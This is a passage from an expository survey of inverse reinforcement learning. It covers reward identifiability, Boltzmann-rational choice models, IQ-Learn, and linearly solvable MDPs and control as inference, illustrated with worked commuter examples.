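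*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action $a$, containing $I - \gamma_1 P_1^a$ and $I - \gamma_2 P_2^a$ side by side. Two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. The test uses only the transitions and discount factors, so we can run it before collecting any demonstrations. If the demonstrators differ only in their discount factors, the condition is that the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank $|\mathcal{S}| - 1$.

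The bicycle example passes this test. A second commuter with $\gamma = 0.5$ would still choose each option half the time under the first reward. Under the second, they would hire a bicycle on 31% of the days when they have none, because paying 1.8 gets them a refund worth only 1 after discounting. They would return it on 69% of the days when they have one.

In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to one policy with $\gamma = 0.95$. The fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. Adding a second policy with $\gamma = 0.25$ recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues randomly generated 100 pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions and found that every pair satisfied the rank condition.

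Even when the test is passed, we may need an unrealistic amount of data to recover the reward. If the second commuter had $\gamma = 0.89$, the deposit reward would predict hiring on 49.5% of days instead of 50%. We would need 10,000 choices just to bring the standard error down to the size of that difference. The theorem also assumes that we know both discount factors, which we can't observe directly.

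Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many demonstrators we have. The weather, for example, is an exogenous variable, meaning it changes regardless of what anyone does. Adding a bonus for sunshine to the reward never changes behaviour, so Rolland and colleagues' rank condition always fails when the state includes such a variable.

This ambiguity is harmless if the weather is also beyond the agent's control in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that the rewards inferred from two environments all give an optimal policy in a third if and only if observing a third demonstrator there would not rule any of them out. They tested this on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, so two demonstrators could not identify the reward. The inferred reward still predicted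 behaviour when the size of the productivity shocks rose from 0.02 and 0.04 to 0.6.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

If the reward depends only on the state, it cancels when we compare two actions in the same state:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b]\big).$$

The policy now gives direct information about $V$. For the coin-tossing commuter, $V$ must be the same with and without a bicycle, so the reward is constant, which rules out the deposit reward.

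The assumption of a state-only reward can also conflict with the data. Hiring and keeping a bicycle both lead to having one tomorrow, so under this assumption they must have the same probability. No state-only reward fits a commuter who hires 30% of the time and keeps the bicycle 60% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove that if a state-only reward fits, it is unique up to a constant exactly when the stacked differences between transition matrices have rank $|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. This is the same condition as for two discount factors. In a deterministic environment, it holds exactly when a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state.

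A commuter who alternates between home and one of two offices fails this condition, because the commuter never chooses between home and an office. Raising the reward at home by $c$ and lowering it at both offices by $c/\gamma$ leaves every choice unchanged.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. A commuter who hires a bicycle on the last day won't get a refund, so they hire with probability 50% under the first reward but 14% under the second. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments with a known horizon, one starting state and a reward that doesn't change over time. The log probability of a trajectory is its reward minus $\log Z$, so the demonstrations determine the reward of every possible trajectory up to a constant. Recovering the reward of each state and action then requires enough trajectories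 that combine states and actions in different ways.

Kim and colleagues represent each state-action pair as a point in a graph, with arrows to the pairs that can follow it. If every pair can eventually lead to every other, the reward can be identified up to a constant over a long enough horizon if and only if the graph is aperiodic. A graph is aperiodic when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single place where the agent can stay put makes the graph aperiodic, so they advise neuroscientists who study mice in a maze to give the animals the option of staying still. The condition again fails for the commuter who alternates between home and an office, because every cycle has an even length.

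Random transitions can prevent a reward from being recovered even when the horizon is finite. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, so a bonus of 10 for being in one state has no effect on behaviour. Cao and colleagues extend the finite-horizon result to random environments in which different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of state visits, provided that the reward at the end is known.

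A short list of features can also settle the matter, because most shaping terms are not combinations of those features. Two weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$ give the same policy exactly when

$$(\theta - \theta')^\top \phi(s,a) = u(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s') \mid s,a]$$

for some function $u$. In the commute where every route is four miles long, a cost of 1 per mile on both roads has this form, with $u$ equal to minus the remaining distance and $\gamma = 1$. That is why we couldn't detect it.

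In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. Two demonstrators were then enough to determine all three weights exactly. The reward had no free additive constant, because no combination of the three features is constant. If the firm's reward also depended on something else, the method could still return a single answer, but that answer would be wrong.

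### The unknown temperature

All these results assume that we know the demonstrator's temperature $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ included, the inverse relation is

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

By the soft Bellman equations, doubling $\alpha$ and $V$ doubles the reward and leaves the policy unchanged. Observing the same commuter in a second environment doesn't reveal the reward's scale, because doubling the temperature and the reward leaves the policy unchanged there too.

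This doesn't affect predictions if the commuter is equally consistent in the new environment, but it matters when we compare people, since someone who chooses erratically will seem to care less about everything. We can use a known price to fix the scale. Suppose a £2 toll reduces the commuter's use of the motorway from 70% to 50%. The log odds fall from 0.85 to 0, so £2 corresponds to 0.85 units of reward, and the temperature is about £2.36. If people don't choose according to a soft-optimal policy, the inferred scale may not mean anything.

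### Learning soft Q first

The inverse relation also makes it possible to learn a reward without solving a planning problem for each candidate. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learn a single function $Q$. It gives the soft value $V_Q(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the policy $\pi_Q = e^{Q - V_Q}$ and the reward

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s') \mid s,a].$$

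With a penalty of weight $\kappa$ on squared rewards, the learner solves

$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_E\big[r_Q(s,a) - \kappa\, r_Q(s,a)^2\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrator's discounted visits. Garg and colleagues prove that their objective is concave in $Q$, although for this penalty the argument needs rewards below $1/(2\kappa)$. The proof also doesn't carry over to the weights of a neural network.

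The soft values cancel along the demonstrator's path, as they did in the likelihood, so the objective equals

$$\mathbb{E}_E\big[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)\big] - \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_E\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big].$$

The first term is ordinary imitation and has the same value for all rewards that produce the same policy, so the penalty determines which of them is recovered. For the coin-tossing commuter, this is the zero reward, even if the deposit reward is the true one.

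Garg and colleagues nevertheless report a high positive correlation between learned and true rewards on standard benchmarks. This is evidence about those tasks, but it does not resolve the ambiguity. They also report that their method outperformed earlier imitation methods on Atari games by a factor of 3 to 7, using a third as much interaction with the environment. The method can be implemented by adding fewer than 15 lines of code to soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic.

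Another approach starts with the policy. Rawat and Rust see promise in methods that combine temporal difference learning, which updates value estimates from observed transitions, with two-step estimators from econometrics. The inverse relation shows how such a method can reduce IRL to classification and regression:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, which gives an estimate of $\pi(a \mid s)$.
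2. Assume a known reward for one action $b$ in every state. The inverse relation for that action becomes $V(s) = r(s,b) - \log \pi(b \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b]$. Solve it by repeatedly regressing the right-hand side on the state, using recorded transitions that follow $b$.
3. Run one more regression to estimate $\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$ for the other actions, and read off their rewards.

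If the regressions are exact, the second step converges because each round shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. The method requires neither a planner nor a model of the transitions. However, the inferred reward is sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions. For example, estimating a probability of 1% as 0.5% changes the reward by 0.69.

The assumed reward matters even more. In the bicycle example, let $b$ be the action of leaving things as they are. If we correctly assume that its reward is 0 without a bicycle and 0.2 with one, the method recovers the deposit reward exactly. If we assume 0 in both states, the method infers a reward of zero for every action, so the reward for returning a bicycle is wrong by 2. This is ten times the error in the assumption, because the 0.2 error accumulates over the days the commuter could keep the bicycle.

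## Is the model a good description of human choice?

To recover a reward from behaviour, a learner has to assume something about how rewards lead to choices. The exponential formula of 2008 came from Jaynes's principle, not from a theory of choice, but a year later Ziebart and colleagues offered it as a model of human behaviour. They gave several reasons why behaviour looks random to an observer. For example, the person may have information that the observer lacks, or the person's decision process may itself be random.

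Many researchers now treat the formula as a description of how people choose, and call it Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

### Three readings of the formula

Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 70% of mornings. On one reading, the 70% is only the forecast that the recorded average justifies. The limit on the forecaster's log loss holds even if the commuter follows a fixed weekly timetable.

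A second reading is that the commuter values randomness. Gleave and Toyer describe the demonstrator as maximising return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a 2015 derivation by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the effort of finding out which option is best, but the derivation covers only a one-off choice.

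On the third reading, the commuter always takes the road they value more that morning, but that value depends partly on things an observer can't see, such as tiredness or a wish to pass a friend's house. These private reasons look like noise to the observer.

A taste for randomness and private reasons lead to the same choices, but they imply different losses when a coin toss replaces the choice. With two equally good roads, the soft value is 0.693 under either interpretation. If someone else tosses a coin to pick the road, a commuter who values randomness loses nothing, but one with private reasons loses all 0.693 because the toss doesn't depend on those reasons.

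### Deriving the softmax from Gumbel noise

Suppose action $a$ is worth $Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, and only the person choosing sees the noise $\varepsilon(a)$. Let each noise term be an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale 1, so that

$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp\big(-e^{-(x+c)}\big), \qquad c \approx 0.577.$$

The best action is worth at most $x$ only if every action is, so we multiply the probabilities:

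$$\Pr\Big(\max_a\,[Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)] \le x\Big) = \prod_a \exp\big(-e^{-(x-Q(a)+c)}\big) = \exp\big(-e^{-(x-V+c)}\big), \qquad V = \log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}.$$

The maximum therefore has a Gumbel distribution too, shifted by $V$. Its mean is $V$, the soft maximum.

Action $a$ wins with a value of $x$ if it is worth $x$ and every other action is worth less. The density of this event is

$$e^{-(x-Q(a)+c)} \prod_b \exp\big(-e^{-(x-Q(b)+c)}\big) = e^{Q(a)-V} \times (\text{density of the maximum at } x).$$

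Integrating over $x$ gives $\pi(a) = e^{Q(a)-V}$, which is the softmax.

The factor $e^{Q(a)-V}$ does not depend on $x$, so the person ends up with an average value of $V$ whichever action they take. The noise on a chosen action therefore averages $V - Q(a) = -\log \pi(a)$. For the commuter who takes the motorway 70% of the time, private reasons add an average of 1.20 to the value of the streets when they take the streets, and 0.36 to the value of the motorway when they take the motorway. The overall average is $0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.7 \times 0.36 \approx 0.611$, which is the entropy of the choice. Under the second reading, this amount is a taste for randomness, and under the third, it is reward that the observer can't see.

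For a sequence of choices, we also have to assume that the noise is drawn independently at each step and does not affect the transitions. The average value of reaching state $s'$ is then $V(s')$, and the soft Bellman equations follow.

This is the dynamic discrete choice model that John Rust published in 1987, extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices. At the same temperature, it gives the same probabilities and soft values as the maximum causal entropy policy. But in Rust's model, people follow a deterministic rule and have no interest in entropy. Economists use such models to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel.

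Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel distribution and independence over time restrictive assumptions, which economists make mainly to keep the computation manageable. Normally distributed noise, for instance, gives no simple formula for the probabilities. The main evidence against the model as a description of people concerns its assumptions of independence between options and over time.

### Optimal values or soft values?

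The name "Boltzmann rationality" refers to two different models. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses it for a softmax over optimal action values, as is common in Bayesian IRL. Robotics papers often use it for a softmax over whole trajectories, which gives the soft-optimal policy in a deterministic environment.

Suppose the motorway has a reward of 0. The streets have a reward of −0.3 and then lead to a choice between two roads, each with a reward of 0. A softmax over optimal values gives the streets a probability of 43%. But their soft Q value is $-0.3 + \log 2 \approx 0.39$, so a soft-optimal commuter takes them 60% of the time, even though they are the worse option. Under a softmax over optimal values, a worse action is never more probable than a better one.

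If Gumbel noise represents a commuter's private reasons for choosing a road, the soft-optimal commuter expects to have such reasons at the junction and values being able to act on them. The other commuter plans as if no such reasons will arise, but is then influenced by them. Soft values did better in the taxi results, though by a small margin in the distance matched. Which model is more realistic depends partly on whether the two later roads offer different things.

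### Near-duplicate options

The soft-optimal policy depends on how the modeller lists the options. If the motorway and the streets are equally good, the policy chooses each 50% of the time. If the modeller records two motorway lanes as separate actions, the policy chooses the motorway 67% of the time, even though drivers gain little from having two lanes of the same road to choose from.

The problem goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which each option has a fixed positive desirability and people choose it with probability proportional to that desirability. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on what else is available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested this in an online study that recruited 80 people and excluded 3 who failed an attention check.

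Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group had two equally long good paths, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right. The other group had the same left path and three similar paths on the right.

| | Left path chosen or predicted |
|---|---|
| Control group, one path on each side | 47.5% |
| Boltzmann prediction with three paths on the right | 23% |
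| LESS prediction with three paths on the right | 47.5% |
| Observed with three paths on the right | 41% |

LESS is the researchers' own model. It divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

$$p(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau, \tau')},$$

where the similarity $s$ falls as the features of the two trajectories move apart. Three near-copies then count as roughly one option.

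The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, only 37 people saw the three right-hand paths, and the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result favors LESS, but the study is small and involves a single artificial choice.

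The result also suggests that a model with label bias may sometimes describe human choice better. If the two routes that share a road are nearly the same, people may choose the separate route closer to half the time, as a softmax over optimal values predicts, than one third of the time.

Bobu and colleagues find that duplicates also distort the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model gives a demonstration with many similar alternatives a low probability even if its reward is high, so the learner draws too weak a conclusion from it, and too strong a conclusion from a demonstration with few similar alternatives. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was better when the learner assumed the model that had generated the data. LESS is therefore an improvement only if it describes how people choose.

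Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The researchers inferred each person's reward repeatedly, using different random samples of alternative trajectories. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, LESS gave more consistent estimates with samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, but not with 300. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, LESS was the less consistent method. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the results don't show which method's estimates were more accurate.

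### People repeat their mistakes

Because the model treats choices as independent over time, a person's past actions don't help predict their next one if we already know the reward and the current state. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, someone walks to work by a longer route four days running, and the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

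Their alternative has the person choose a policy once and keep to it. Policies with a higher expected return $J(\pi)$ are more probable:

$$p(\pi) \propto p_{\text{base}}(\pi)\, e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $\beta$ is one over the temperature and $p_{\text{base}}$ describes which policies are likely before we consider reward. Each observed action then updates the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' rule. With the base distribution that Laidlaw and Dragan use, which favours consistent people, and two equally good roads, one morning on the motorway raises the predicted probability of the motorway from 50% to 86%. Four mornings raise it to 95%. The maximum entropy forecast stays at 50%.

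The new model and the Boltzmann model were tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each game lasted about three minutes, and the models predicted a player's next action. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained directly on other people's games, although it had used no human data before the game began.

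The Boltzmann model failed partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. It predicted better when the researchers left those actions out, but still not as well as the other two models. The researchers also assumed that players cared only about the game's reward, and they chose the temperature so that the simulated player could still score. The model might have predicted better with a reward and temperature fitted to the players.

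Ziebart and colleagues had already noticed a related problem with timing. If the state doesn't record how long an activity has lasted, a person with a fixed policy has the same chance of stopping at every moment. Someone who brushes their teeth for 90 seconds on average would then stop within the first ten seconds about one time in ten, but real durations cluster around a typical value.

Some of these failures have simple remedies. Adding elapsed time to the state allows realistic durations, and *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the temperature vary from state to state. A learner can also account for habits by adjusting the reward, for example by inferring that the walker likes the longer route. This corrects the prediction, but the inferred preference is false if the walker is only following a habit.

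### How a wrong choice model affects the inferred reward

Skalse and Abate worked out when such errors matter, assuming the learner has unlimited data but the wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses. They asked whether the inferred reward still gives the right optimal policies in the same environment, and whether it still ranks all policies correctly.

| Learner's model | Optimal policies are still right if | Full ranking is still right if |
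|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | never | never |
| Softmax over optimal values | the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | only the temperature is wrong |
| Soft-optimal policy | no simple condition | only the temperature is wrong |

The soft-optimal model is less robust to misspecification than a softmax over optimal values, as the example with the two later roads shows. Suppose the streets are now 0.3 better than the motorway, and a commuter who follows a softmax over optimal values takes them 57% of the time. A learner who assumes a soft-optimal commuter also assumes that the choice at the junction adds 0.69 to the streets' appeal. It therefore concludes that the streets are 0.39 worse than the motorway, and wrongly recommends the motorway. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the result about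 temperature and adds that the error in the temperature may depend on the reward.

None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong transition probabilities. The same is true if it has the wrong discount factor, except where actions don't affect the next state. These results require exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected small errors in the discount factor to have small effects on the ranking of policies. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error instead and concludes that a very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward.

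The discount factor shows how this can happen. Suppose a commuter sometimes pays to service a bicycle today for a benefit worth 2 in ten days. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that benefit is worth 0.70 today. If the learner uses $\gamma = 0.95$ instead, a benefit of only 1.16 explains the same behaviour, so the learner underestimates the reward by 42%.

A departure from rationality does less harm if the learner knows what it is, and it can even help. In the earlier example, the bridge is open half the time, and the reward is −3 when it is closed and 1 for the motorway. We now want to learn whether an open bridge is worth 1 or 3 to the commuter. A perfectly rational commuter takes the motorway in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the commuter's behaviour. A commuter who always believes the bridge has a 90% chance of being open values the bridge route at 0.6 in the first case and 2.4 in the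 second. They take the bridge only in the second case, so we can infer the reward from their choice.

The advantage depends on which rewards we want to tell apart, and we must know about the mistaken belief to get it. A learner who thinks this commuter is rational would conclude that an open bridge is worth more than 5. Sometimes the reward is clear enough that we can estimate beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game and used their serves to infer how well the players thought each direction would work.

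### Why researchers still use it

A model that gives every action a positive probability can learn from any set of demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling humans, who often depart from optimal behaviour in complex tasks. If the model instead assumes perfect rationality, a single suboptimal action can rule out the true reward.

The more realistic alternatives are also harder to compute. Laidlaw and Dragan's model requires a distribution over all possible policies, rather than the single set of action probabilities that defines a soft-optimal policy. They approximate this distribution with a neural network that takes 1,000 random numbers as an extra input, and report that its training is prone to instability.

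The model is often good enough to predict how groups behave. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. This is strong evidence that the method can learn useful preferences from human data, though better recommendations don't show that the predicted probabilities are right for any one driver.

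A group's choices can follow the softmax formula even if none of its members chooses randomly. Suppose each driver has fixed private reasons for preferring one road, and these reasons vary across drivers like Gumbel noise. The softmax then gives the right share of drivers on each road, even after a toll changes the rewards. But it mispredicts repeated choices by the same driver. If 70% of drivers always take the motorway, the model gives yesterday's motorway drivers a 70% chance of taking it again today, although all of them will.

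## How does it relate to control as probabilistic inference?

The 2008 formula is inaccurate in random environments because it assigns values to actions as if the agent could change the odds of each outcome by accepting a penalty. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) studies problems in which the agent can do this. For these problems the formula is exact, and planning reduces to solving linear equations.

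### Paying to change the odds

A linearly solvable MDP has states and a reward $r(s)$, but no list of actions. It has passive dynamics $p(s' \mid s)$, the transition probabilities when the agent does nothing. In each state the agent chooses probabilities $u(s' \mid s)$ for the next state, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)$ is subtracted from its reward. The agent can't choose transitions that are impossible under the passive dynamics.

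*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that costs the agent 1 when it lands heads. Doing nothing costs 0.5 on average, and making tails certain costs $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The best choice is to lower the chance of heads to 27%, for a total cost of 0.38.

The optimal value satisfies

$$V(s) = r(s) + \max_u \sum_{s'} u(s' \mid s)\Big(V(s') - \log\frac{u(s' \mid s)}{p(s' \mid s)}\Big).$$

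Apart from the weights $p$, this is the maximisation of value plus entropy that led to the soft maximum. Its solution is $u^*(s' \mid s) \propto p(s' \mid s)\,e^{V(s')}$, and the maximum is $\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,e^{V(s')}$. Substituting $z = e^V$ then gives

$$z(s) = e^{r(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, z(s'),$$

which is linear in $z$.

Suppose an agent wanders between home, a junction and work. Under the passive dynamics it stays at home or moves to the junction with equal probability, and from the junction it goes back home or on to work with equal probability. Each step spent at home or at the junction has a reward of −1, and the trip ends at work, where $z = 1$. The equations are

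$$z_H = \tfrac12 e^{-1}(z_H + z_J), \qquad z_J = \tfrac12 e^{-1}(z_H + 1).$$

| State | $z$ | $V$ | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.043 | −3.14 | to the junction, 81.6% |
| Junction | 0.192 | −1.65 | to work, 95.9% |
| Work | 1 | 0 | none |

Going straight to work with certainty would give a total of −3.39, which is −2 for the two steps minus $2\log 2$. The agent gets a higher total by leaving some chance of a detour.

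If the rewards are large in magnitude, the KL penalty hardly matters and shortest path lengths can be read from the values. With a reward of −40 per step instead of −1, the value of home is −81.4. Dividing by −40 gives 2.03, which rounds down to the correct two steps. Todorov applied this method to a map of 190,914 internet routers and recovered every path length to a chosen destination, about five times faster than with dynamic programming. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear because $z(s')$ becomes $z(s')^\gamma$.

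### Where the trajectory formula is exact

Combining the last two results, the optimal transition probabilities are $u^*(s' \mid s) = p(s' \mid s)\,e^{r(s)} z(s')/z(s)$. When we multiply them along a trajectory, the intermediate $z$ values cancel:

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}}{z(s_0)},$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's passive probability and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. In the example, the direct trip to work has a passive probability of 1/4 and a reward of −2, so its optimal probability is $\tfrac14 e^{-2}/0.0433 \approx 0.78$. Multiplying 81.6% by 95.9% gives the same number.

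This is the distribution that Snoswell and colleagues derived from KL divergence, with the passive dynamics as the reference. Its bias towards favourable transitions is no longer a mistake, because the agent can change the transition probabilities and is penalised for departing from the passive dynamics. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) concludes that MaxEnt IRL solves the inverse problem for an agent with uniform passive dynamics. The match needs a small correction if states have different numbers of exits. A junction with four exits contributes a factor of 1/4 to the passive probability, so its reward in the linearly solvable problem must be higher by $\log 4$.

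Since the probabilities add up to 1, $z(s_0)$ is the average of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over passive trajectories. We can therefore estimate it by simulating the uncontrolled system many times, though this is inefficient if uncontrolled trajectories rarely earn a high reward. Hilbert Kappen pioneered this approach, known as path-integral control, for continuous systems in 2005. In these systems, the passive dynamics include random noise of size $\sigma$, and the agent applies a force $u$ through the same channels as the noise. Over a short time $h$, the KL penalty is $h\|u\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, a standard measure of control effort.

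### Reading the reward off the values

Dvijotham and Todorov's inverse method, OptV, starts from recorded transitions $(s_n, s'_n)$ of an optimal agent whose passive dynamics are known. Apart from a constant, their log likelihood is

$$\sum_n \Big(V(s'_n) - \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_n)\, e^{V(s')}\Big).$$

This is concave in $V$, and evaluating it requires no planning. Once OptV has found the best $V$, it computes the reward from

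$$r(s) = V(s) - \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, e^{V(s')}.$$

An observer sees the three-state agent leave home for the junction 81.6% of the time, so the junction's value must exceed home's by $\log(0.816/0.184) \approx 1.49$. The agent's choices at the junction imply that work's value exceeds home's by 3.14. Setting $V = 0$ at work gives home a value of −3.14, and the formula then recovers home's reward of −1.

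Dvijotham and Todorov say that in a linearly solvable MDP, unlike in an ordinary one, the policy determines the reward uniquely. This requires the reward to depend only on the state, and even then it fails for a commuter who alternates between home and one of two offices.

Another method from the same paper, OptQ, fits the reward directly. Its optimization problem is also convex, but it must solve the forward problem at every step. MaxEnt IRL is a special case of OptQ and has the same drawback.

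Their first comparison used a grid world that was an ordinary MDP. Each move reached the intended neighbour 90% of the time, and all methods received the exact visit frequencies of the optimal policy. At every grid size, OptV was faster than the methods of Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and colleagues. MaxEnt IRL gave the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and colleagues recovered the optimal policy exactly, while the cost of OptV's policy was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on one of size 40. OptV recovered a value function close to the true one, which Ng and Russell's method did not.

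On an inverted pendulum, OptV's policy had an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for that of Syed and colleagues. But the problem belongs to the class OptV is designed for, and the researchers approximated the continuous actions with only 10 values for Abbeel and Ng's method and 70 for Syed and colleagues' method. OptV also benefited from exact frequencies. In a related task with 12,000 recorded transitions, it did poorly when it stored a separate value for each state, but a version with ten adjustable basis functions recovered the values much better.

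### When real actions cannot produce the chosen odds

In a deterministic environment, choosing an action amounts to choosing the next state, so the agent's freedom is realistic. That freedom is usually unrealistic in a random environment, where, for example, the agent in the grid world cannot raise its chance of a successful move from 90% to 99%.

To handle an ordinary MDP, Todorov embeds it in a linearly solvable one. He chooses the passive dynamics and state rewards so that the $u$ corresponding to each real action has that action's original cost. He then solves the linear problem and replaces each optimal $u$ with the closest real action. In a machine repair problem, the resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimal one, and a random policy 64% worse. However, the method has no error bounds.

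Todorov considers it a significant limitation that, in continuous systems, control and noise must act through the same channels. A car that can only accelerate and brake cannot counteract a crosswind, so the theory doesn't cover this case. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, later extended the class to Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence. This extension changes how control is penalized but doesn't remove the agent's unrealistic freedom.

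### Treating success as evidence

Todorov also pointed out that the trajectory formula has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the passive probability as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood of some unspecified measurement. Kappen, Marc Toussaint, Konrad Rawlik and others have used this idea to turn planning into probabilistic inference. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) is a standard account for ordinary MDPs.

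Levine adds a binary variable $O_t$ to each step, where $O_t = 1$ means that the step was "optimal", and sets

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

The probability that a step is optimal is the exponential of its reward. This is valid only if no reward is positive, which we can ensure by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. Before any conditioning, all actions are equally likely. The policy is the probability of each action given that every step from now on is optimal. If two roads have rewards of −1 and −2, their steps are optimal with probabilities of 0.368 and 0.135, so the conditional probabilities of the roads are 73% and 27%, as given by the usual softmax.

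For longer problems, let $m_t(s,a)$ be the probability that all steps from $t$ onwards are optimal after action $a$ in state $s$. These quantities are called backward messages, and one pass from the end computes them all:

$$m_t(s,a) = e^{r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m_{t+1}(s'), \qquad m_t(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a m_t(s,a).$$

The logs of the backward messages are soft Q and soft V values, apart from a $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ term that comes from the uniform prior over actions. This term has no effect on the policy if every state has the same number of actions. If the number varies, the term cancels the bonus that soft values normally give to states with more actions.

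Taking the log of the first equation gives

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V_{t+1}(s')}.$$

In a deterministic environment this is the soft Bellman equation, but in a random one it is the optimistic recursion from 2008, under which the commuter took the bridge 79% of the time.

Under a correct application of Bayes' theorem, success is evidence of good luck as well as good choices. For example, learning that someone became rich makes it more likely that they once bought a lottery ticket, but that is a poor reason to buy one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) likewise observes that conditioning on reaching a goal favours trajectories with lucky transitions.

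Using a different query doesn't solve the problem either. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) considers the most probable sequence of actions, averaged over what the environment might do. This sequence works as a plan in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the agent can't react to what happens because every action is fixed in advance.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine solves this by finding the closest distribution, measured by KL divergence, that a real agent could produce. The transition probabilities are fixed at their real values, and only the policy can vary. The same fix led from the 2008 formula to the causal one. The transition probabilities cancel from the divergence, so the best policy maximises expected reward plus causal entropy and satisfies the soft Bellman equations. This is a form of structured variational inference, which replaces a distribution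 with the closest member of a more convenient family.

For the bridge commuter, the log of the exact partition function is $\log 12.79 \approx 2.55$, while the best realistic policy achieves a reward plus entropy of 1.31. The difference, 1.24, is the KL divergence between that policy's trajectory distribution and the exact conditional distribution, and it is the smallest that any realistic policy can achieve.

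People normally use variational approximations because the exact answer is too hard to compute. Here the exact answer is available, but it describes an agent that can influence random outcomes, and fixing the dynamics prevents this. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that under a looser approximation, the dynamics again favour high-value states. Levine calls fixing the dynamics "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from the probabilistic framework, then shows that it counts as variational inference.

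According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one benefit of the framework is that planning and IRL become two queries in the same model. Any advance in approximate inference may then help with both.

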